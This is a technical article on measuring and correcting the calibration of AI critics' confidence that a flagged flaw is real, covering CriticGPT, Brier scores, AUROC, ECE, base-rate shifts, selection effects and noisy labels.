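# Calibration of AI critics' confidence that a flagged flaw is real

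## What a critic's confidence in a flag means

A critic is a language model that reviews a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a summary, and reports specific flaws in it. Each report is called a flag. Some flags describe errors that don't exist, and the wording rarely shows which ones. A critic can also attach a confidence level to each flag, such as 90%. The critic is calibrated if these numbers match how often its flags are real, so that nine in ten of the flags it marks 90% are real, and six in ten of those it marks 60%. Calibrated confidence would help a programmer choose which flags to investigate, and would help an automated system choose which to act on without human supervision. Most of the tools for checking calibration come from older work on weather forecasts and statistical classifiers.

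OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) contains a convenient example. The task asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. The solution, which ChatGPT wrote, converts the requested path to an absolute one and then checks how it begins:

```
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
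```

OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, flagged this line as insecure because a user could bypass it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) or a directory with a similar name. It recommended a comparison with `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. The flag included no confidence level, but suppose it had ended with "90% confident". What would make that number right?

This one flag can't show whether the critic's stated confidence was accurate. The flaw is real, because the path `/safedir-old/notes.txt` begins with the required characters and the function therefore opens a file it should refuse. But that outcome is almost as consistent with a stated confidence of 60% as with one of 90%. Testing the number requires gathering many flags that the critic marked at about 90% and counting how many were right, which can mean at least four things.

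### Four events behind one number

A score on the `/safedir` flag might be the probability of any of these events:

- faulty work: the code is wrong somewhere;
- a real flaw: the particular flaw in the flag exists as described;
- a serious flaw: it exists, and it matters to the people who use the code;
- a successful repair: acting on the flag leaves the code correct.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes the full version of the example with all of CriticGPT's comments, which show how these meanings differ. In a second comment, CriticGPT flags that the function opens files only for reading, which it says "could create unintended vulnerabilities". The task never asked for write access, and read-only access is if anything safer. A confidence of 90% in that comment would be right if it meant that the work is faulty, because the hole in the path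 check is still there, but wrong if it meant that the flaw named in the comment is real. In a third comment, CriticGPT flags that the function prints error details. The function does print them, but whether that matters depends on who sees the output, and McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstates the severity of the lesser issues.

Even for the good flag, the last event does not occur, because the remedy it names closes only one of the two holes it describes. `os.path.commonpath` compares whole directory names, so it would reject `/safedir-old`. But neither it nor the function that made the path absolute follows symbolic links, so that hole would stay open.

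Three of the events nest. A serious flaw is a real flaw, and a real flaw makes the work faulty, so for a given flag and a given body of information

$$\Pr(\text{serious flaw}) \le \Pr(\text{real flaw}) \le \Pr(\text{faulty work}).$$

Successful repair is not part of the chain. A repair can fail even when the flaw is real, as above, and a mistaken flag occasionally prompts a rewrite that happens to remove some other bug.

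The difference matters most when people take a score for one event and use it for another. A verifier is a language model that judges whether a piece of work, or one step of it, is correct. It doesn't have to name a flaw, so its score is usually about whether the work is faulty. A reader of a flag first wants to know whether the named flaw exists, which has to be checked separately against evidence such as a failing test or an expert's finding.

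### Where the number comes from

There are three common ways to get a confidence score. Stated confidence is a probability or rating that the model writes in its answer, such as "90% confident". Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict word, such as "buggy" or "correct". Users of a finished product often can't access these probabilities. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated runs that reach the same verdict.

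These measures can disagree for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so anyone reporting a result has to say which they measured. Sampling agreement is also harder to measure for flags because two runs rarely describe a flaw in the same words. Before counting agreement, somebody must decide whether "insecure prefix check" and "similar directory names bypass the filter" are one flag or two.

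### Saunders and colleagues: a score for each critique

A per-flag score appeared early in this line of work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a team at OpenAI, fine-tuned language models to criticise summaries of short texts, and trained the same models on two separate yes-or-no judgments. "Critiqueability" asks whether an answer contains flaws, which is the faulty-work event. "Helpfulness" takes the answer together with one critique and asks whether that critique is valid and helpful. Human labelers supplied the training judgments, roughly 42,000 of them for helpfulness. The score for either question is a token probability:

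$$s = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}.$$

In the experiments on human assistance, labelers saw up to eight model-written critiques of a summary, sorted by helpfulness score, with each score displayed. This is much like attaching a percentage to a flag, but the score doesn't measure only whether the flaw is real, because "valid and helpful" also includes some judgment of whether the point is worth making. Labelers could be lenient in that judgment. In one published sample, they accepted corrections of "principals" to "principles" in a summary about human rights policy.

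The two scores can be far apart. One sample concerns a short answer about Noël Oakeshott's family. The model gave a critiqueability score of 0.480, about even odds that the answer had any flaw, and then gave 0.948 to the critique that the answer should name her children. This need not break the inequality above, because the model gave the second score with the critique in its input, and a good critique is new information about the answer. But reading the 0.480 as confidence in that flag would greatly understate the model's confidence.

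Larger measurements show the same separation between detecting a poor answer and naming its flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared choosing the better of two answers by critiqueability score with choosing by the severity of the flaw that the model's own critique exposed. The critiqueability score did better for summaries, even though people checked the critiques, so the models could apparently detect poor answers without stating their faults. Severity did better for addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, perhaps because an exact checker vetted the critiques. McAleese and colleagues later found the opposite failure in code. They trained verifiers to detect whether somebody had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest verifier was most confidently wrong, critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time.

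### Calibration and discrimination

Write $s_i$ for the score on flag $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it is not. The scores are calibrated if

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the critic uses. Discrimination is a separate property: how well the scores rank real flaws above false ones, whatever their absolute values. Precision is the share of all flags that are real.

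One of the random samples that Saunders and colleagues published is small enough to work through by hand. The question was what is strange about a story, and the answer was that the story is about a world with an eighth day. The model produced six distinct critiques, and a labeler judged each. The calculation here counts a "yes" as a real flaw.

| What the critique asks for | Score $s$ | Judged helpful? | $(s-y)^2$ |
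|---|---|---|---|
| Mention that not everyone lives in all eight days | 0.790 | yes | 0.044 |
| Mention that the Transitioners exist | 0.744 | no | 0.554 |
| Mention the Transitioners ("could") | 0.722 | yes | 0.077 |
| Be less vague; mention the Transitioners and Evangeline | 0.713 | no | 0.508 |
| Mention the Transitioners ("should") | 0.709 | no | 0.503 |
| Use clearer pronouns | 0.033 | no | 0.001 |

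The Brier score is the mean of the last column,

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2,$$

here 0.281, and lower is better. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real flaw has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{real}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{real}} = s_{\text{false}}).$$

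An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pairing each of the two critiques that have a "yes" with each of the four that have a "no" gives eight pairs. The scores order seven of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.875. The ranking is good, but the scores are much too high, with a mean of 0.62 when the precision is 0.33.

The two critiques in the one misordered pair, scored 0.744 and 0.722, make practically the same point, but their human labels contradict each other. No score that tracks a flag's content could match both labels. It makes sense to check how consistent the human labels are before blaming a critic for miscalibration.

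Replacing all six scores with the precision, 1/3, makes the calibration perfect, because exactly a third of the flags are real. The Brier score improves to 0.222. But the AUROC falls to 0.5, and the scores no longer help a reader with time for only two of the six flags choose which to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), makes the general point that a constant predictor equal to the overall success rate is calibrated but uninformative. Conversely, halving every score in the table changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

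A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, and that Lin and colleagues recount, explains how the Brier score handles both properties. Group the flags by the score they received, with $n_k$ flags at score $s_k$, of which a share $\bar{y}_k$ are real, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall precision. Then

$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (s_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

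Reliability is the calibration error, and resolution is the reduction in the Brier score for separating flags that are usually real from flags that usually are not. A constant confidence equal to precision has zero of each, so its Brier score is the uncertainty term alone, which for the six flags is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = 0.222$. Useful confidence scores have to give a lower Brier score than that, and on this answer the model's Brier score was not lower.

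### Reliability diagrams and the trouble with bins

Six flags are too few for a calibration curve. Saunders and colleagues printed ten such samples, with a total of 70 critiques, and pooling them gives a rough curve. The labelers judged 39 of the 70 critiques helpful, a precision of 0.56.

| Score range | Critiques | Mean score | Share judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 21 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
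| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 15 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 13 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Here the high scores lie near the diagonal and the low ones lie above it, so labelers accepted low-scored critiques more often than the model's scores implied. Over the 70 critiques, the AUROC is 0.78 and the Brier score is 0.208, compared with 0.247 for a constant score equal to precision.

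Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the flags into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score, takes the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share of real flaws, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share real in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\bigr|.$$

For the same 70 critiques, the ECE is 0.124 with the five bins above, 0.144 with ten bins of equal width, and 0.083 with a single bin. Wide bins can lower the ECE because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low, while narrow bins can raise it because each contains so few flags that chance alone creates a gap between the average score and the fraction of flags that are real. Lin and colleagues report that the choice of bins can change which of several methods ranks first. An ECE is therefore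 hard to interpret unless it is reported with its bins and some measure of discrimination.

These 70 critiques are an illustration and provide far too little evidence to judge the model. They concern only ten answers, and critiques of the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Of the thirteen critiques in the top range, seven are about the Oakeshott answer, and four of those seven are requests for the names of the same children. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 70, which is a problem for any test that draws many flags from few pieces of work.

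Computing these measures takes little work and requires only a score and a verdict for each flag. Yet in what they describe as a spot check of technical reports for nine recent model families, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results. The verdict is harder to get than the score. A benchmark with one known bug per program can show that a critic found that bug, but not whether the critic's other flags are real.

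### CriticGPT and the price of finding more bugs

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews ChatGPT's answers, mainly code, to help the people who rate those answers for training. To build it, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as though they had caught it in review. The contractors then compared several critiques of each altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

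Contractors rated separately, on a seven-point scale, whether a critique caught the known bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained a "fake problem". A single quality score would not distinguish these. The contractors agreed far more often about the known bug than about the rest, which is some evidence that raters judge more consistently against a written description of a flaw than from a general impression of quality.

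Fake problems were common. In one published review of an encryption function, McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the critic's comments describes a bug that does not exist, but they do not say which. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT but considerably more than human reviewers, and McAleese and colleagues concede that the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs is "still quite high". People who worked from CriticGPT's draft, often by deleting comments, produced critiques with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of human reviewers working alone. They missed some of CriticGPT's errors, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing an invented bug. The form recorded only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, so a critique with one bad comment out of four counts the same as a critique with four.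 The reported rates therefore do not give the precision per flag.

Catching more bugs and inventing more bugs went together. The chance that a critique included the known bug rose with the number of claims it made, and so did the chance of a spurious one. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting with a procedure they named Force Sampling Beam Search. The program forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the answer, which obliges it to comment on something, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation, and repeats for four rounds. From the 28 critiques that accumulate, it selects the one with the largest value of

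$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

Increasing $\lambda$ shifts the preference from short, cautious critiques to longer ones, which miss fewer real flaws but include more invented ones. The paper does not establish which balance is best for training.

The setting controls how many false flags the critic produces on average. A reader can't use it to tell which of the four comments on the screen is false, and can infer at most the precision at that setting, which is the same for every flag. The reward-model score is somewhat more informative. When McAleese and colleagues used it to choose which answers people should re-examine, the high-scoring critiques exposed more real problems and contained fewer invented ones. But the score applies to a whole critique and predicts which critique a contractor would prefer, so it can't be read as the probability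 that a particular flaw exists.

CriticGPT also saw only short snippets, so it could not check a suspected flaw against the rest of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's later reviewer, which can search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI tuned this reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss more bugs, according to *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary by the software vendor ZenML.

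## What probability theory requires of the score

Whether it is worth missing more bugs to avoid false alarms depends on how common bugs are in the code under review. With the same skill, a critic can be mostly right on one project and mostly wrong on another, so a confidence level that fits one project will be wrong on the other. Bayes' rule gives how much the frequency of bugs changes the probability that a flagged bug is real.

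### How many flagged items are flawed

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of reviewed items that contain a flaw before any review. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct items that it flags. Out of all items, a share $\pi d$ are flawed and get a flag, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ are correct and get one anyway, so

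$$\Pr(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested language models as reviewers of small hardware designs, half of them buggy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both detected 96.5% of the bugs, but GPT-5.4 also flagged 28.9% of the correct designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 1.8%. The formula gives the share of flagged designs that would be buggy at different base rates:

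| Base rate | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 98% |
| 10% | 27% | 86% |
| 2% | 6% | 52% |

If 100 of 1,000 designs are buggy, GPT-5.4 would flag about 97 of the buggy ones and 260 of the 900 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged designs would be correct.

The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

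$$\frac{\Pr(\text{flawed} \mid \text{flagged})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{flagged})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, $d/f$, measures how much evidence a flag provides. It is about 3.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54 for Claude Haiku 5.5. At a base rate of 10%, a bug flagged by GPT-5.4 has a 27% chance of being real. If GPT-5.4 caught every bug, that would rise to only 28%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 43%.

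A low false-alarm rate is hard to measure precisely. Claude Haiku 5.5's 1.8% rate comes from two false alarms on 114 correct designs, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 6.2%. At a base rate of 50%, this uncertainty matters little, since about 94% of flagged designs would be buggy even at the top of the interval. At a base rate of 2%, the share of flagged designs that are buggy could be anywhere from 24% to 90%.

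Calibration requires the average score over all flags to equal the share of flags that are real. With one flag per design, that share can't exceed the probability in the table, because a flag on a buggy design may name a flaw the design doesn't have. So if a tenth of the designs GPT-5.4 reviewed were buggy, calibrated scores for its flags would average at most 27%, however convincing each flag looked.

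### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Suppose that a critic's scores are calibrated on a test set with base rate $\pi_0$, and that a team then uses the critic on work with base rate $\pi_1$. On the test set, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{score } s \mid \text{flawed})}{\Pr(\text{score } s \mid \text{correct})}.$$

If the last ratio is the same on the new work, only the base-rate factor changes. The corrected score $s'$ then satisfies

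$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. When the base rate of flaws falls from 50% to 10%, the base odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the flag's odds fall to 4/9 and its probability of being right falls to about 0.31. Counting items gives the same answer. Suppose the critic assigns 0.80 to 8% of flawed items and 2% of correct ones. Among 1,000 flawed and 1,000 correct items, 80 flawed and 20 correct items get that score, so 80% of those flags are right. Among 200 flawed and 1,800 correct items, 16 flawed and 36 correct items get it, so about 31% are right. At the 10% base rate, a flag would need an original score of about 0.97 to have an 80% chance of being right.

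*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a medical example in which the same symptoms should lead to different diagnoses during an outbreak than before it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) includes a case where even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated at the old base rate, must be corrected for the new one.

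The correction assumes that flawed and correct items each look as they did before and that only their proportions have changed, which statisticians call label shift. This assumption is often doubtful for code. A mature project may have few bugs because tests and reviewers have already removed the obvious ones, leaving those that are hardest to recognise. The defective programs in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), for example, had all passed one set of tests before any auditor saw them. Correct code can also look different, for instance if it follows conventions that the critic mistakes for errors.

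The AUROC provides a partial check on this assumption. Label shift leaves it unchanged (*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, 2025), so if the critic ranks flawed items less well on the new work than on the test set, something other than the base rate has changed. An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

The correction also carries over any error in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows mathematically that the error stays the same size in log-odds, although it may grow or shrink as a probability. For example, if a critic reports 0.90 at a base rate of 50% when the right score is 0.80, its score is ten points too high. After correction to a base rate of 10%, the critic's score becomes 0.50 and the right score becomes 0.31, so the error grows to nineteen points.

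A model's stated confidence may barely respond to the base rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, with a confidence level for each recommendation, and checked whether the items existed in a catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every model and catalogue, while the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were therefore underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. Ravikumar suspects that they were rating the quality of the recommendation rather than the chance that the item existed. The study didn't test critics, but a critic that reports 90% confidence whatever the base rate would be calibrated only where 90% of its flags were real.

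### When a flag is worth showing

Someone who has a calibrated probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to interrupt a programmer. Trębacz and colleagues describe the decision at OpenAI as a comparison of expected benefits and costs. Let $P$ be the probability that the flag is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct flag saves, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the further damage that a false alarm does. The value of showing the flag is

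$$P \times S - V - (1-P) \times F.$$

Hiding the flag has a value of zero, so it makes sense to show it when this expression is positive. Collecting the terms in $P$ gives $P(S+F) > V+F$, or

$$P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

The following two cases are invented, with losses measured in minutes of a programmer's time. In a payment system, a missed bug takes 600 minutes to trace and repair, checking a flag takes 10, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm to concentration and trust. The cut-off is 30/620, or about 0.05. In a script that a single analyst uses, the missed bug would take only 30 minutes to trace and repair, and everything else is the same. The cut-off is then 30/50, or 0.60.

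The flag whose score fell from 0.80 to 0.31 is worth showing in the payment system but not in the script. A team that forgot the correction would show it in the script too, expecting to gain $0.80 \times 30 - 10 - 0.20 \times 20 = 10$ minutes. On average it would lose about 15 minutes, since $0.31 \times 30 - 10 - 0.69 \times 20 = -14.5$. A hundred such flags would waste about 24 hours. In the payment system the same overconfidence does no harm, because 0.80 and 0.31 both exceed the cut-off. A score that is too low can also do harm. If a flag in the script should score 0.80 but scores 0.50, it stays hidden and the team misses an average gain of 10 minutes.

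When checking a flag is more trouble than the flaw itself, the cut-off exceeds 1 and even a flag that is certain to be correct should stay hidden. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. The formula also simplifies by treating each flag separately. Programmers who have just dealt with several false alarms may start to ignore the reviewer, so the harm from another one probably depends on how many came before it.

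### How selection can break calibration

Applying a cut-off to the scores doesn't disturb their calibration. If 80% of the flags with a score of 0.80 are real, a cut-off at 0.60 keeps all of them, and 80% of them are still real. Other ways of choosing flags are less safe. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive the exact condition. With $y = 1$ for a real flaw, as before, let $A$ be 1 if the flag survives selection and 0 if it does not. If the scores were calibrated before selection, the survivors with score $s$ satisfy

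$$\Pr(y=1 \mid s, A=1) - s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, A \mid s)}{\Pr(A=1 \mid s)}.$$

Filtering flags preserves calibration only if, among flags with the same score, real ones are as likely to be kept as false ones. In an example from Somani and colleagues, 1,000 items have a score of 0.10, and 100 of them are positive. A filter with extra information keeps 200 of the items, 40 of them positive. The kept items are therefore positive 20% of the time, twice their score. A program that tested a critic's flags and discarded those that failed could have the same effect, because the remaining flags would deserve more confidence than their scores indicate.

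Selection can also make scores too high. On the Microsoft advertising platform that Somani and colleagues studied, the calibration error of a relevance score rose from between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points before filtering to about 8 points afterward. The model was the same, but the filters had kept ads that were less relevant than their scores implied.

When a critic keeps only the highest-scoring of several flags, whether it keeps a given flag depends on the other flags' scores as well as that flag's own, and the other scores can contain information about the program. Somani and colleagues, however, classify this as selection on the score alone.

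Suppose that half of all programs are flawed and, to keep the arithmetic short, that a flag is real exactly when the program is flawed. The critic gives a score of 0.80 to 80% of its flags on flawed programs and 20% of its flags on correct ones, and a score of 0.20 to the rest. These scores are calibrated, because 80% of the flags scored 0.80 are real, as are 20% of the flags scored 0.20. Now suppose the critic independently samples several flags for each program and keeps only the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

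| Flags sampled per program | Flawed programs that yield a 0.80 | Correct programs that yield a 0.80 | Kept flags with 0.80 that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 53% |

With enough samples, every program yields a flag with a score of 0.80, so that score provides no information beyond the base rate of 50%. The discarded flags would have helped distinguish flawed programs from correct ones, because ten samples from a flawed program include about eight scores of 0.80, while ten from a correct program include about two. If the critic instead showed every flag with a score of 0.80, four in five would still be real.

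*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by the company that makes the models, measured this effect in verifiers that score answers rather than flags. Answers to which one verifier gave 80–90% confidence were correct 92% of the time, but only 78% of the time when they were the highest-scoring of 32. When Zhuang and colleagues calibrated scores on single answers and then selected the highest-scoring of 16, the winners' scores were overconfident for 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. They also prove that the winner's accuracy at a given score can't rise as the number of candidates grows, provided that easier problems produce higher scores and that answers with the same score are more often right on easier problems. Scores stay calibrated after selection if they already account for everything the selection uses, including the rival answers'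 scores.

A cut-off chosen on unselected work can fail for the same reason. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) set cut-offs meant to limit the share of errors among accepted solutions to maths problems. The method often could not certify any cut-off. When it did certify one and a verifier then chose each solution from 32 candidates, errors exceeded the target by 12% to 52% in three of four combinations of model and scoring method.

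Searching for critiques that a scoring model rates highly, as CriticGPT's search does, can do more damage, because the search also affects which critiques the critic writes. Wording that raises the score without making the flaw more likely to exist becomes more common among the selected critiques. A score calibrated on ordinary critiques would therefore need a new check on those the search produces. Somani and colleagues accordingly recommend measuring calibration at the point where people or programs act on the scores.

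### Wrong and missing labels

So far the calculations have assumed that somebody knows which flaws are real. In practice the labels come from an answer key, a test suite or a human rater, and all of these make mistakes. Among the flags with a given score, let $m$ be the share that are real. Let $a$ be the probability that a false flag gets the label "real", and $b$ the probability that a real one does. The share of flags with that label is then

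$$\tilde{m} = a(1-m) + bm = a + (b-a)m.$$

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses this relation to estimate calibration from several imperfect labels.

An incomplete answer key has $a = 0$ and $b$ below 1. Suppose a critic gives 100 flags a score of 0.90 and 90 are real, but the key lists only 60 of those 90 flaws. The other 30 count as false, so the measured share of real flags is 60%. The critic is perfectly calibrated but looks 30 points overconfident. Recalibrating it against this key would lower the scores to 0.60, and the flags would no longer exceed the cut-off for the analyst's script.

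Benchmarks with planted errors are especially prone to gaps in the answer key. The key in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) contains 150 errors that a model inserted into 30 pieces of work, and a correct report of a flaw that was already there counts as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives no precision for its code reviewers because a comment missing from the reference list may still be valid. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) searches for such gaps in its key of 136 issues. A concern that isn't in the key becomes a candidate for closer human examination if at least three independent families of review tools raise it. Their agreement is weak evidence, though, since tools with similar training may make the same mistake.

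Test suites can mislabel code as correct or as buggy. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* counts any flag on code that passes the hidden tests as a false positive, even if the flag identifies a real bug that the tests miss. Mahmud found the reverse error in six hardware designs that were labeled "buggy" only because of quirks in the simulation. Before Mahmud removed them, those six accounted for half of all the apparent missed bugs, and any flag on them would have counted as a successful detection.

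Random labelling mistakes distort measured calibration even if they are equally common in both directions. If a tenth of real flaws are labelled "false" and a tenth of false ones are labelled "real", then the fraction labelled real is $\tilde{m} = 0.1 + 0.8m$, where $m$ is the fraction that are real. Flaws that a calibrated critic scores at 0.95 are labelled real 86% of the time, and those it scores at 0.05 are labelled real 14% of the time. The critic's scores therefore look too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom.

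Bad labels can reverse the direction of the apparent error. Of the toys that Ravikumar checked, 93.8% were in the catalogue according to a common rule for matching titles, but 48.9% were according to human judgment. The models' average confidence was between the two, so it would look too low by the matching rule and too high by the human count.

If $a$ and $b$ are known, solving the equation for $m$ removes the bias:

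$$m = \frac{\tilde{m} - a}{b - a}.$$

This doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies this kind of correction within each bin of a calibration measure, using only the bin's average rate of label errors. But estimating $a$ and $b$ takes a set of carefully checked labels, and a small set can give impossible results. Ravikumar had only three checked examples of films outside the catalogue, and the correction produced negative rates of invented films for three of the four models. The error rates may also vary with the score, for example if raters can see the critic's confidence and accept high-scoring flags more readily. A single pair of values for $a$ and $b$ would then leave some of the bias in place.

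## Experiments comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Correcting a score for the base rate or for bad labels is worthwhile only if the score contains useful information. Several experiments have compared stated confidence, token probabilities and sampling agreement. They tested confidence in answers to questions or in verdicts on answers, rather than in individual flags, so their results apply only partly to critics.

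### Computing each score

Suppose a verifier has read the `/safedir` function and must reply with one word. Before it writes anything, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. It might give 0.54 to "buggy", 0.06 to "correct" and the remaining 0.40 to other openings, such as "The" or "This". Normalising over the two verdict words, as Saunders and colleagues did with "Yes" and "No", removes the other openings:

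$$s = \frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.06} = 0.90.$$

The raw 0.54 depends partly on whether the model was about to give a one-word answer, which has little to do with bugs. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured how much normalising helps. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.788. For GLM-4 9B, another open model, the average AUROC over seven tasks hardly changed. Their program retrieved only the 20 most probable tokens and assigned zero probability to any verdict word not among them, so a model that strongly favours one verdict can get a score of exactly 1.

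Researchers can get a model's stated confidence just by prompting for it. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to give their choice of the better of two answers, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. A model that doesn't reason beforehand therefore states its confidence before it has written any reasons. Other researchers ask for the confidence in a second message, after the model has answered.

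To measure sampling agreement, Tian, Han and colleagues ran a similar prompt ten times with some randomness, took the majority choice, and used its share of the votes as the confidence.

### Verdicts that follow written reasoning

Normalising is not enough when a verifier writes out its reasoning first. Once the text contains "the check accepts `/safedir-old`, so a path can escape", the next verdict word will almost certainly be "buggy". Its probability then measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong. For code $x$ and reasoning $r$,

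$$\Pr(\text{buggy} \mid x) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid x)\,\Pr(\text{buggy} \mid x, r),$$

and a single run gives only one term of the sum.

If five runs give "buggy" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.97, the average is 0.79, although four of the runs, taken alone, would suggest near certainty. Counting verdicts gives almost the same number, 0.80, because probabilities this close to 0 or 1 add little information beyond the verdicts. The average is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.19. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take around 75 runs if the later ones varied as much as the first five.

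In practice, how close the verdict word's probability gets to 100% probably varies by model. In the token-probability test by Tian, Han and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, had an accuracy of 78.3% and an ECE of 6.8 percentage points. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the model's mean confidence was at most about 85%. The paper doesn't specify whether the model wrote out its reasoning before the verdict in that test. If it did, one run can be more informative than the imaginary example suggests.

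### The dispute of 2022 to 2024

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) was the first large study, and its results for token probabilities were encouraging. It used models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all trained only to predict text, with no later training on human feedback. A model answered a question, then was given its own answer and assigned a probability that it was true. The questions involved trivia, arithmetic, school maths, predicting the last word of a passage and writing short Python functions.

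These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included several worked examples, and less so without them. More examples improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues took the examples at random from the test itself, so the examples showed the model roughly how often such answers were right, which may explain the difference. Self-evaluation also improved when the model saw several of its other attempts before judging one.

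By 2023, the most widely used models were chatbots trained on human feedback. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on three sets of factual questions. TriviaQA contains trivia, SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. They concluded that stated confidence was usually the better calibrated. The ECE for GPT-4 shows the pattern:

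| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

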